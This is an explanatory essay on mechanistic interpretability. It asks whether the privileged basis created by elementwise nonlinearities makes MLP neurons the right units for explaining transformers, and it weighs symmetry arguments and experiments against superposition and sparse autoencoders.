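# Does a privileged basis make MLP neurons the right units of explanation?

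## Neurons, the residual stream and what makes a basis privileged

Transformers are the neural networks behind current large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal numbers to try to work out how it computes its outputs. To explain this, they need to divide the network into parts. One obvious candidate in the architecture is the neuron, a single number inside a layer, together with the weights that feed it and the weights it feeds. Neurons are easy to find, and there is a fixed list of them, but researchers have disagreed for years about whether they are the right parts.

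Much of the disagreement is about geometry. The numbers in a layer form a vector, which can be described using different sets of axes. Neurons are one choice, and learned directions that combine many neurons are another, which became more popular. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued for returning to neurons, partly because the neurons of one kind of layer form what researchers call a privileged basis. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) agree that these neurons form a privileged basis but add that a privileged axis need not represent a single thing. The structure of a transformer block explains what the term "privileged basis" means and how much could follow from it.

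### One token through a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token then has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

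The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice. An attention layer comes first and brings in information from other tokens. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) follows and works on each token's vector separately. If $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block $i$, then the stream $r$ changes as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

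After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream vector into a score for every possible next token.

The MLP layer does its work in three steps. Call its input $x$: the stream vector after attention, which the model first rescales in a normalisation step. The up-projection, a matrix, turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. Each number is the dot product of $x$ with one row of weights. A nonlinear function then acts on each of these numbers separately. In the simplest version the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally the down-projection, a second matrix, brings the list back to the length of the stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. Leaving out constant terms,

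$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

A neuron is one entry of $h$. Its input vector (a row of $W_{\text{up}}$) determines what it responds to, and its output vector (a column of $W_{\text{down}}$) determines what it adds to the stream.

As a toy example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, the MLP has three neurons, and $x = (2, -1)$. The neurons have input vectors $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$, so the dot products are 1, −2 and 2, and after ReLU the neurons' values are 1, 0 and 2. The second neuron's value is zero, so it contributes nothing, whatever its output vector is. If the other two neurons have output vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, the layer's output is $1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.5, -1) = (2, -2)$. Adding this to the stream changes it from $(2, -1)$ to $(4, -3)$.

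Researchers use the word "neuron" for different objects. Here it always means an entry of $h$, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Arora and colleagues point out that some comparisons of neurons with other units instead used the entries of the output $m$, which has the same coordinates as the stream. De Varda and colleagues use the word for the coordinates of the stream itself. Findings about one of these objects do not necessarily apply to the others.

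Most current models use a gated version of the MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several designs in which two matrices, not one, process the input, and the layer multiplies their results entry by entry. The one called SwiGLU computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. A single neuron with gate vector $g$ and up vector $u$ therefore has the value

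$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU, which Shazeer calls Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the parameters added by the extra matrix, and the SwiGLU model still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU model (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). The paper offers no explanation for this and credits "divine benevolence". Model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted the design (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

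A ReLU neuron's value is zero or positive, but gating allows a SwiGLU neuron's value to be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) covers this in detail. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = -2$, the value is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream, though it would add it in another context. The choice of which sign is positive is a convention, because reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A SwiGLU neuron also depends on two directions in the stream, $g$ and $u$, whereas a ReLU neuron depends on one.

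### Axes and rotations

An arrow on a sheet of paper extends three units east and four units north. With east and north as axes, its coordinates are $(3, 4)$ and its length is 5. If we turn the axes until the first one points along the arrow, its coordinates become $(5, 0)$. A second arrow, $(4, -3)$ in the old axes, becomes $(0, -5)$ in the new ones. Both arrows keep their lengths and remain at right angles to each other. A choice of axes is called a basis, and turning the axes is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. The arrows themselves give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another.

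The residual stream is a lot like that sheet of paper. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a matrix and adds its output through another matrix. Let $R$ be any rotation, and replace the stream vector $x$ with $Rx$. If every matrix $W$ that takes input from the stream becomes $WR^{\top}$, then

$$(WR^{\top})(Rx) = Wx,$$

because $R^{\top}$ undoes $R$. Apply $R$ to the embeddings and to everything the layers add to the stream as well, and the new model computes the same function as the old one with entirely different numbers in its stream. Elhage and colleagues drew the consequence in their 2021 paper: the coordinates of the stream have no special standing.

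The usual normalisation step depends on the basis, because it subtracts the average coordinate and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) removed this dependence by training a model whose normalisation has a single scale and no subtraction. They then rotated the trained model at random, which barely changed its test loss of about 3.02. The same paper reports that a few stream coordinates hold values far larger than the rest, which would be unexpected if the axes were interchangeable.

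This freedom doesn't exist inside the MLP, because an elementwise nonlinearity gives different results in different axes. For example, ReLU would turn the second arrow into $(4, 0)$ in the old axes and $(0, 0)$ in the new ones.

### Features, superposition, and two tools

Interpretability researchers care about axes because they hope to find features along them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates and works with one that mentions neurons, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper also assumes, as much of the field does, that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation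 space, and that an activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features, so we can't read a network just by labelling each neuron with one feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. They list several possible causes, the simplest being that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons measure east and north, while two features lie along perpendicular axes turned at an angle to those directions. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

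Superposition is another possible cause. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network learned to represent only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions, but when they were rare enough, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference because each active feature looks a little like its neighbours, but the interference does little harm if features seldom occur together.

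A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to recover feature directions that do not coincide with neurons. It is trained to reconstruct a vector of activations as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAEs as an answer to superposition in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

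A circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Researchers look for one by scoring units for their influence on the output, keeping the highest-scoring ones and checking how much of the behaviour remains when they neutralise the rest. They must first choose which kind of unit to use, such as neurons or SAE features. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that neurons are already part of the network, whereas finding other directions often requires an extra component, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

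### What "privileged" means

The closing notes of the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues define a basis as privileged if something in the model's design, such as an activation function like ReLU, pushes features to line up with the axes. According to the notes, the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are the tokens, the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on each other token) and the MLP activations, so the residual stream does not have one.

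*Toy Models of Superposition* took up the idea a year later and explained it in terms of symmetry. If only matrices act on a vector, one can change the axes at will and compensate in the matrices, so no axis differs from any other direction. An activation function breaks this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a basis that is privileged in this way, because asking whether a neuron is interpretable is otherwise pointless. If the 17th coordinate of a vector depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, its failure to mean anything reveals nothing about the network. They state that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee that they will.

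Later definitions differ subtly. Bereska and Gavves call a basis privileged if the architecture distinguishes its axes from arbitrary directions. Arora and colleagues keep the 2021 wording, in which the architecture also encourages features to align with the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who ask why the residual stream has outsized coordinates, are studying a basis that training seems to favour although the architecture does not. It therefore helps to say each time whether the architecture or the training process privileges a basis.

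Even with that settled, the phrase tends to carry three claims at once:

- The architecture treats these axes differently from other directions. One can check this by reading the model's equations, before any training takes place.
- Features line up with these axes. This is a claim about a particular trained network, and it can be true to a degree, for instance if each feature involves a handful of neurons.
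- These axes are the best units for explaining the model. Whether that is so depends on what the rival units are and on what one wants from an explanation.

None of these claims entails the next. The architecture can single out an axis that ends up responding to a mix of unrelated features. Even if features line up neatly with neurons, the most useful explanation of some behaviour could involve groups of neurons or something coarser still. The middle claim may also need to be split. De Varda and colleagues separate whether an axis recurs in independently trained networks from whether it matches a feature that people can name, and an axis could recur without matching such a feature. The following sections test each step from one claim to the next, beginning with what the nonlinearity establishes.

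## The argument from the nonlinearity for treating neurons as units

The architectural case for neurons is easiest to see against a layer with no nonlinearity, where there is no case to make. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network of two matrices, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, with the hidden vector $W_1x$ in between. Take any rotation $R$, apply it to the hidden vector, and let the second matrix undo it:

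$$(W_2R^{\top})(RW_1x) = W_2W_1x.$$

As in the residual stream, changing the coordinates doesn't affect the output, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of axes.

With a ReLU between the two matrices, rotating the hidden vector before the ReLU and rotating it back afterward can change the result. For example, the ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 0)$. Neither coordinate is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

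Rotating back is only one way to attempt a repair, and perhaps some other matrix $B$ would do better. Three vectors are enough to rule this out:

| Before the ReLU | ReLU applied directly | Rotated by 45 degrees, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

$B$ would have to turn each vector in the last column into the one beside it. But $(0.71, 0.71)$ is the average of the two vectors above it, so any matrix must send it to the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which is $(1, 0.5)$. The vector beside it in the table is $(1, 0)$, so no matrix can recover the original hidden vector.

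### Which changes of axes remain

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out in general which changes of axes survive an elementwise nonlinearity $\sigma$. Let $z$ be the vector before the nonlinearity. We apply an invertible matrix $A$ to it and ask whether some matrix $B$ has the same effect afterwards:

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

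Differentiating the $i$-th coordinate with respect to $z_j$ gives

$$\sigma'\big((Az)_i\big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ has two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. If we hold $z_j$ fixed and vary $z_k$, the right side stays constant but the left side changes, unless $\sigma'$ is the same everywhere, which would make $\sigma$ a straight line. So each row of $A$ can have only one nonzero entry, and $A$ can reorder and rescale the coordinates but not mix them. Godfrey and colleagues proved this for every function that is neither constant nor linear and has a derivative at all but finitely many points.

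How much rescaling remains depends on the function:

- With ReLU, we can renumber the neurons, and we can multiply a neuron's input vector by any positive number if we divide its output vector by the same number, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(3z) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Negative numbers don't work, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.
- With Softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth relative of ReLU, only renumbering is left. Its value at zero is 0.69 however much we stretch the input, so there is nothing for the output vector to cancel.
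- With SwiGLU, we can renumber the neurons, and we can multiply a neuron's up vector $u$ by any nonzero number, negative ones included, if we divide the output vector by it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves this, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same rescaling rule. The sign is free because $u$ acts outside the SiLU. The gate vector $g$ has no such freedom, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out: doubling the input of SiLU from 1 to 2 raises its value from 0.73 to 1.76, which is more than double.

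The theorem covers functions of a single number, and a SwiGLU neuron depends on two, but nearly the same argument works. Suppose matrices $A$ and $C$ change the axes of the gate values $p$ and the up values $q$, and a matrix $B$ compensates, so that $\mathrm{SiLU}(Ap) \odot Cq = B(\mathrm{SiLU}(p) \odot q)$. Matching the coefficients of $q_j$ gives $\mathrm{SiLU}((Ap)_i)\,c_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(p_j)$. Wherever $c_{ij}$ is nonzero, the $i$-th new gate value can depend only on the $j$-th old one, so mixing is again impossible.

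In a layer with 3,072 neurons, a rotation has about 4.7 million independent angles. ReLU leaves none of these free to vary, only 3,072 scale factors and the order of the neurons. Godfrey and colleagues also show that the remaining symmetries are enough to find the neuron axes. Up to sign, these axes are the only directions that can belong to a finite set that every remaining symmetry maps onto itself.

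The strongest version of the argument for neurons starts from the premise that if two sets of numbers describe the same network equally well, whatever they share is a fact about the network and whatever differs belongs to the description. Such a redescription can turn a direction in the residual stream into any other direction, but each neuron remains a single neuron, with at most a new index, a new scale and sometimes a new sign. Sweeney shows that changing the residual stream's axes and adjusting the matrices to match leaves every value inside the MLP unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues cautiously suggest that this could justify the common practice of studying individual neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them, at least in layers with the right kind of activation function.

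### Where the privilege comes from

A neuron has a read side, its input vector, and a write side, its output vector. Only the read side distinguishes neurons from other directions.

To see this, rotate the hidden vector $h$ after the nonlinearity instead of before it. The down-projection is a matrix, so it can absorb the change:

$$(W_{\text{down}}R^{\top})(Rh) = W_{\text{down}}h.$$

As in the two-matrix network, the architecture provides no way to tell the neuron axes from any others, given only the hidden vectors and everything the model does with them afterwards. For example, the down-projection can pick out the sum of neurons 12 and 40 as easily as neuron 12 alone.

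What makes the neuron axes different is how the model computes $h$ in the first place. Each neuron's value depends on one projection of the input, $g \cdot x$, or on two projections if the MLP is gated. Other directions in the hidden space lack this property. For example, take two ReLU neurons with input vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -2)$. The first depends only on $x_1 + x_2$ and the second only on $x_2$. The direction halfway between them has the value

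$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2)\big],$$

and no single projection of the input determines it. Neurons are the simplest functions of the input that the hidden layer contains, and the others are sums of them.

The traces of these simple functions persist in the layer's output, even though the down-projection is linear. A ReLU neuron puts a crease in the layer's output along the set of inputs where $g \cdot x = 0$, because its contribution switches on there. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, build their proofs on the fact that an invertible linear map cannot erase or move such a crease. A smooth function such as Softplus leaves a band of curvature in place of the crease, which serves the same purpose. So if two networks match up to a linear map both before and after the nonlinearity, then each neuron that the task makes use of in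 one must correspond to a single neuron in the other, up to rescaling for ReLU and exactly for Softplus. (Whether independently trained networks match this well is an empirical question.)

The crease argument also fills a gap in the symmetry argument. Godfrey and colleagues let $z$ take any value, but a transformer's up-projection typically maps a vector to one with four times as many entries, so most values of $z$ never occur, and more changes of axes might in principle be harmless. With ReLU, the creases still identify the neurons.

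But the argument applies only to neurons whose nonlinearity affects the model's output. For ReLU, Yamins and Nayebi require that the neuron's outgoing weights are not all zero and that its preactivation is positive on some of the data and negative on the rest. If a neuron is positive on every input, it acts as a linear map, and one could fold it into the surrounding matrices without loss. So although all neurons in a layer have the same equations, in practice the nonlinearity fixes some of them as units much more firmly than others.

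### Rotating trained networks and moving the axes

Brown and colleagues tested whether a trained network can adapt to a rotation. They took a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it on the same data. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining did not restore the original accuracy. The drop in accuracy grew with depth and was about as large as when they gave the frozen layers untrained random weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error significantly.

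The comparison with random weights is striking because a rotation preserves all the information in a vector and the distances between vectors. The useful part of what the layer had learned must have depended on which directions the nonlinearity acted on. The experiment provides no evidence about the write side. If Brown and colleagues had rotated the values after the nonlinearity, the next layer could have undone the rotation exactly.

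Another possible objection is that any large change to a frozen layer reduces a network's accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues ran a control for this in 2022 on a similar network. They applied either random rotations or random permitted changes, which reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors, and then fine-tuned the later layers for 50 epochs. The permitted changes reduced accuracy significantly less than the rotations did.

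Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, found the renumbering that best matched the neurons of one to those of the other, and measured how well the matched neurons correlated. The correlation stayed far below 1, and it hardly changed as they widened the networks by a factor of up to 32. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. So a trained network depends on its own neuron axes, but many different sets of neurons seem to work about equally well. If neurons are the right units for explaining a network, this is a fact about that network, and the explanation need not apply to another.

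Besides accuracy, Godfrey and colleagues studied whether the nonlinearity affects how interpretable the axes are. They used network dissection, which counts the units in an image network that respond to a visual concept from a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, which has a ReLU on the output of each residual block, the count fell as they rotated the axes away from the neurons. The count stayed level in a version trained without that ReLU, and rose in a ConvNeXt, another design with no nonlinearity at that point. The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. This is better evidence for treating neurons as units than the retraining experiment, because it connects the nonlinearity to the alignment of recognisable features. However, it comes from image networks and depends on a list of concepts that people chose in advance.

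In ordinary networks the nonlinearity acts along the neuron axes, so it is hard to tell whether features align with the nonlinearity's directions or with the axes themselves. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by building activation functions that act along other directions. In one case, a layer with 24 neurons had a tanh (an S-shaped function) acting along 48 chosen directions, few of which coincided with the neuron axes. Bird trained small autoencoders with such functions to reproduce images of handwritten digits or CIFAR photographs, then measured where the activations had clustered. The method sweeps a cone around a full circle in the plane of two chosen directions and records the fraction of activation vectors inside it at each angle.

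Before training, the fraction was low at every angle. After training, it peaked whenever the cone pointed along, or directly opposite to, one of the directions the activation function used. No comparable pattern appeared along the neuron axes. Bird placed no activation function directly before the layer under study, so the clustering could not simply be the tanh squashing its own output. He also avoided normalisation and other components that might favour particular axes. Some planes showed a great deal of clustering and others almost none.

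A follow-up experiment by Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, shows that the elementwise form matters, and that nonlinearity alone isn't enough. It compares the ordinary tanh with a version that shrinks the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The elementwise and symmetric functions agree exactly along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Rotating the symmetric function's input rotates its output in the same way, so it favours no axis. Networks with the elementwise function tended to develop discrete clusters arranged around the axes, while networks with the symmetric one kept their representations continuous. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to worse image reconstruction, which suggests that some of the alignment is a side effect of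 the function and doesn't reflect the data.

Bird's experiments are the most direct evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity causes activations to align with its axes. But the networks are tiny and have no gating or residual stream, so the experiments are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in a language model.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the SiLU:

$$h = (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

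*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) studies bilinear layers because their weights are easier to analyse. Language models that use these layers perform almost as well as those with SwiGLU. Bilinear layers are the hardest case for the argument from the nonlinearity, because they have neurons but no elementwise nonlinear function.

The entry-by-entry multiplication need not single out the neurons, because the gate values and up values both come from the same $x$. It would single them out if the two could vary independently. Suppose two bilinear neurons have the same output vector. The first has $(1, 0)$ as both its gate vector and its up vector, so its value is $x_1^2$. The second has $(0, 1)$ as both, so its value is $x_2^2$. Together they add $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ times the output vector to the stream. If we rotate the pair, so that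 the first neuron uses $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$ as both vectors and the second uses $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$, the individual values change but their sum is still $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ for every input. The layer's output therefore gives us no more reason to call the original pair its real units than the rotated pair. The same rotation would change the output of two ReLU neurons, because it would move their creases.

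Pearce and colleagues propose other units. They pick a direction $d$ in the layer's output and ask what makes the output large in that direction. If neuron $a$ has gate vector $g_a$, up vector $u_a$ and output vector $o_a$, the answer is a quadratic function of the input:

$$d \cdot m = x^{\top}Qx, \qquad Q = \sum_a (d \cdot o_a)\,g_a u_a^{\top}.$$

Only the symmetric part of $Q$ contributes, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. So

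$$d \cdot m = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term depends on a single projection of the input, and the terms don't interact. This property made neurons special in a ReLU layer, but here the eigenvectors have it. Even a single neuron can split into two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs. For example, if its gate vector is $(1, 0)$ and its up vector is $(0, 1)$, its value is $x_1x_2$, which equals $\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2$.

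The eigenvectors seem to be useful in practice. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that the leading eigenvector for a digit often picks out a characteristic stroke and is similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the size of the network (1 would mean identical directions). In a six-layer language model trained on simple stories, they examined an SAE feature that is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. An approximation using only two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's value when the feature was active. In larger samples, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from their top two eigenvectors.

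This approach has drawbacks that using neurons does not. A layer has one list of neurons but a different set of eigenvectors for every output direction, and someone has to choose the directions first. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs, which depend on the data used to train them. The eigenvectors for any one direction must also be perpendicular, though features may not be. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that an eigenvector has a single meaning.

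SwiGLU lies between the two cases. When a gate value is large and positive, SiLU returns almost the same number, so the neuron behaves almost exactly like a bilinear one. Very close to zero, SiLU is roughly $z/2$, which is also nearly linear. Only the flat part on the negative side and the bend between the two nearly linear regions tie the layer's function to its particular neurons. The argument therefore holds for SwiGLU models, but its strength depends on how often their gate values fall in the bend. A ReLU network would be a cleaner case, but most current language models don't use ReLU.

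### How far the argument goes

The argument establishes that the architecture of a standard MLP treats neuron axes differently from other directions. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the nonlinearity contributes, which may be surprisingly little in some layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted a linear map to each MLP layer in several models, replaced the layer with it, and measured the increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text). In GPT-2 Medium, replacing layer 8 raised perplexity by only 1.6%, and replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3%. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised it by more than 3.7%. The increases were often larger in the Pythia models. In the smallest one, replacing any of the layers tested raised perplexity by at least 8.6%. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer raised it by 513%, although the increase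 was under 4% for several middle layers.

To the extent that a linear map can replace a layer, the opening derivation applies to that layer, and its neurons lose their special status. I would not rely too heavily on this, because Balogh replaced layers one at a time, in models that are small and old by current standards.

The averages also obscure a skewed distribution. The nonlinearity made almost no difference for most tokens, but it mattered a great deal for a small minority, depending on the context. The argument for neurons is strongest in those cases.

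Even where the nonlinearity is essential, a neuron that the architecture singles out need not be a sensible unit by itself. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the same output vector but opposite input vectors, so that their inputs are $z$ and $-z$. Their joint contribution along that output vector is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$. No permitted change of axes mixes the two neurons, and each has its own crease at $z = 0$. Yet together they compute an absolute value, which is most naturally described in terms of the pair.

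The argument also cannot show that features line up with neurons, because the nonlinearity makes the neuron basis privileged "by construction", as de Varda and colleagues put it, before training starts. A network with random weights has the same symmetries as a trained one, but its neurons represent nothing learned. Bird's experiments suggest that the nonlinearity pulls features towards the neuron axes during training. But the down-projection can combine neurons freely, so a feature can also lie along a direction that many neurons share, and training may favour such directions because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

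## The argument for directions that do not line up with neurons

Researchers who look for features in other directions can still accept that neurons are privileged. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* that activation functions give features an incentive to line up with neurons, but "if the gains to sparse coding are large enough, this incentive will get overwhelmed". Sparse coding here means storing many rarely active features in a smaller number of neurons. On this view, we can't tell from the architecture alone whether the incentive outweighs the gains.

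Neurons are in short supply because a language model can use an enormous number of facts that seldom come up. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues mention that models know about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the researchers, whose names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost always be inactive. Many facts can share the same neurons because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

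As features become rarer, the interference between them falls faster than their frequency. Suppose a layer stores two nonnegative features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, unless both features are active at once. If each is independently active on 10% of inputs, both are active on 1% of inputs. Making each feature 100 times rarer, so that it is active on 0.1% of inputs, makes this overlap 10,000 times rarer, or one input in a million.

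Storing more features than dimensions depends on reading the features back with a nonlinear function. For two features in one dimension, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU readout, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. The kind of function that makes neurons a privileged basis therefore also lets rare features share neurons with little error.

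### Computing absolute values with too few neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* tests this trade-off in a layer with a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues first trained small networks with a ReLU hidden layer to reproduce their inputs. This was a poor test because the task doesn't need the ReLU. When possible, training shifted the neurons into the positive range, where they act linearly.

They therefore chose a task that requires the nonlinearity: for each input $x_i$, output its absolute value. The network was

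$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h + b).$$

An exact solution needs a pair of opposite neurons for each feature, as in the absolute-value example above. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, so at most 20 features could have a pair to themselves. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with the error on feature $i$ weighted by $0.8^i$. These weights fall so quickly that the last 80 features together carry only about 1% of the total. Elhage and colleagues then varied how often the features were active:

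| Chance that a feature is active | What the neurons did after training |
|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | Each neuron served a single feature |
| 10% | A few neurons also served other features slightly |
| 3% | A small number served many features of low importance |
| 1% or 0.3% | More neurons were shared, and among more features |
| 0.1% | Every neuron served many features |

Every run used the ReLU and the same number of neurons. Only the rarity of the features changed, and making them rarer was enough to move the network from one feature per neuron to many. At intermediate levels of rarity, some neurons in a layer represented a single feature while others represented several, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

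In some of the shared neurons, one feature unexpectedly interfered with the other much more than the reverse. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It adds 1 to the output for A, which is correct, and 4 to the output for B, which should be 0. If A is 0 and B is −1, the neuron's value is ½. It adds 1 to the output for B, which is correct, and only ¼ to the output for A. A second neuron fixes the large error by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into zero. Anyone who examined only the first neuron would misunderstand what the network computes.

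Many neurons in these networks gave one feature a large weight and others small weights. Judged by its strongest activations, such a neuron therefore seemed to have a single meaning, and the other features showed up only when it was weakly active. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

The experiment shows that a privileged basis is compatible with heavy sharing. We can't infer from it how much sharing occurs in a language model, because Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features and how rare they were, and nobody knows either quantity for real text. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. We can't infer the amount of sharing from polysemantic neurons either, because perpendicular features also produce them when their directions don't line up with neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition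 by the overlap between feature directions rather than by what neurons respond to.

In the earlier task of reproducing the input, with ten features and five neurons, the rarest features shared neurons, but each still corresponded to a pair of them. This suggests that a feature without its own neuron may still involve only a few neurons, rather than lying in an arbitrary direction.

### Strengthening the incentive to align

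If two pressures compete, one could try to help the weaker one. *Softmax Linear Units*, which appeared a few months before the toy models, describes an attempt to do this by changing the activation function. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total:

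$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

A large value in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, so $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ remains roughly $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. A pattern spread over several neurons shrinks, so $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)$. This favors features that line up with neurons.

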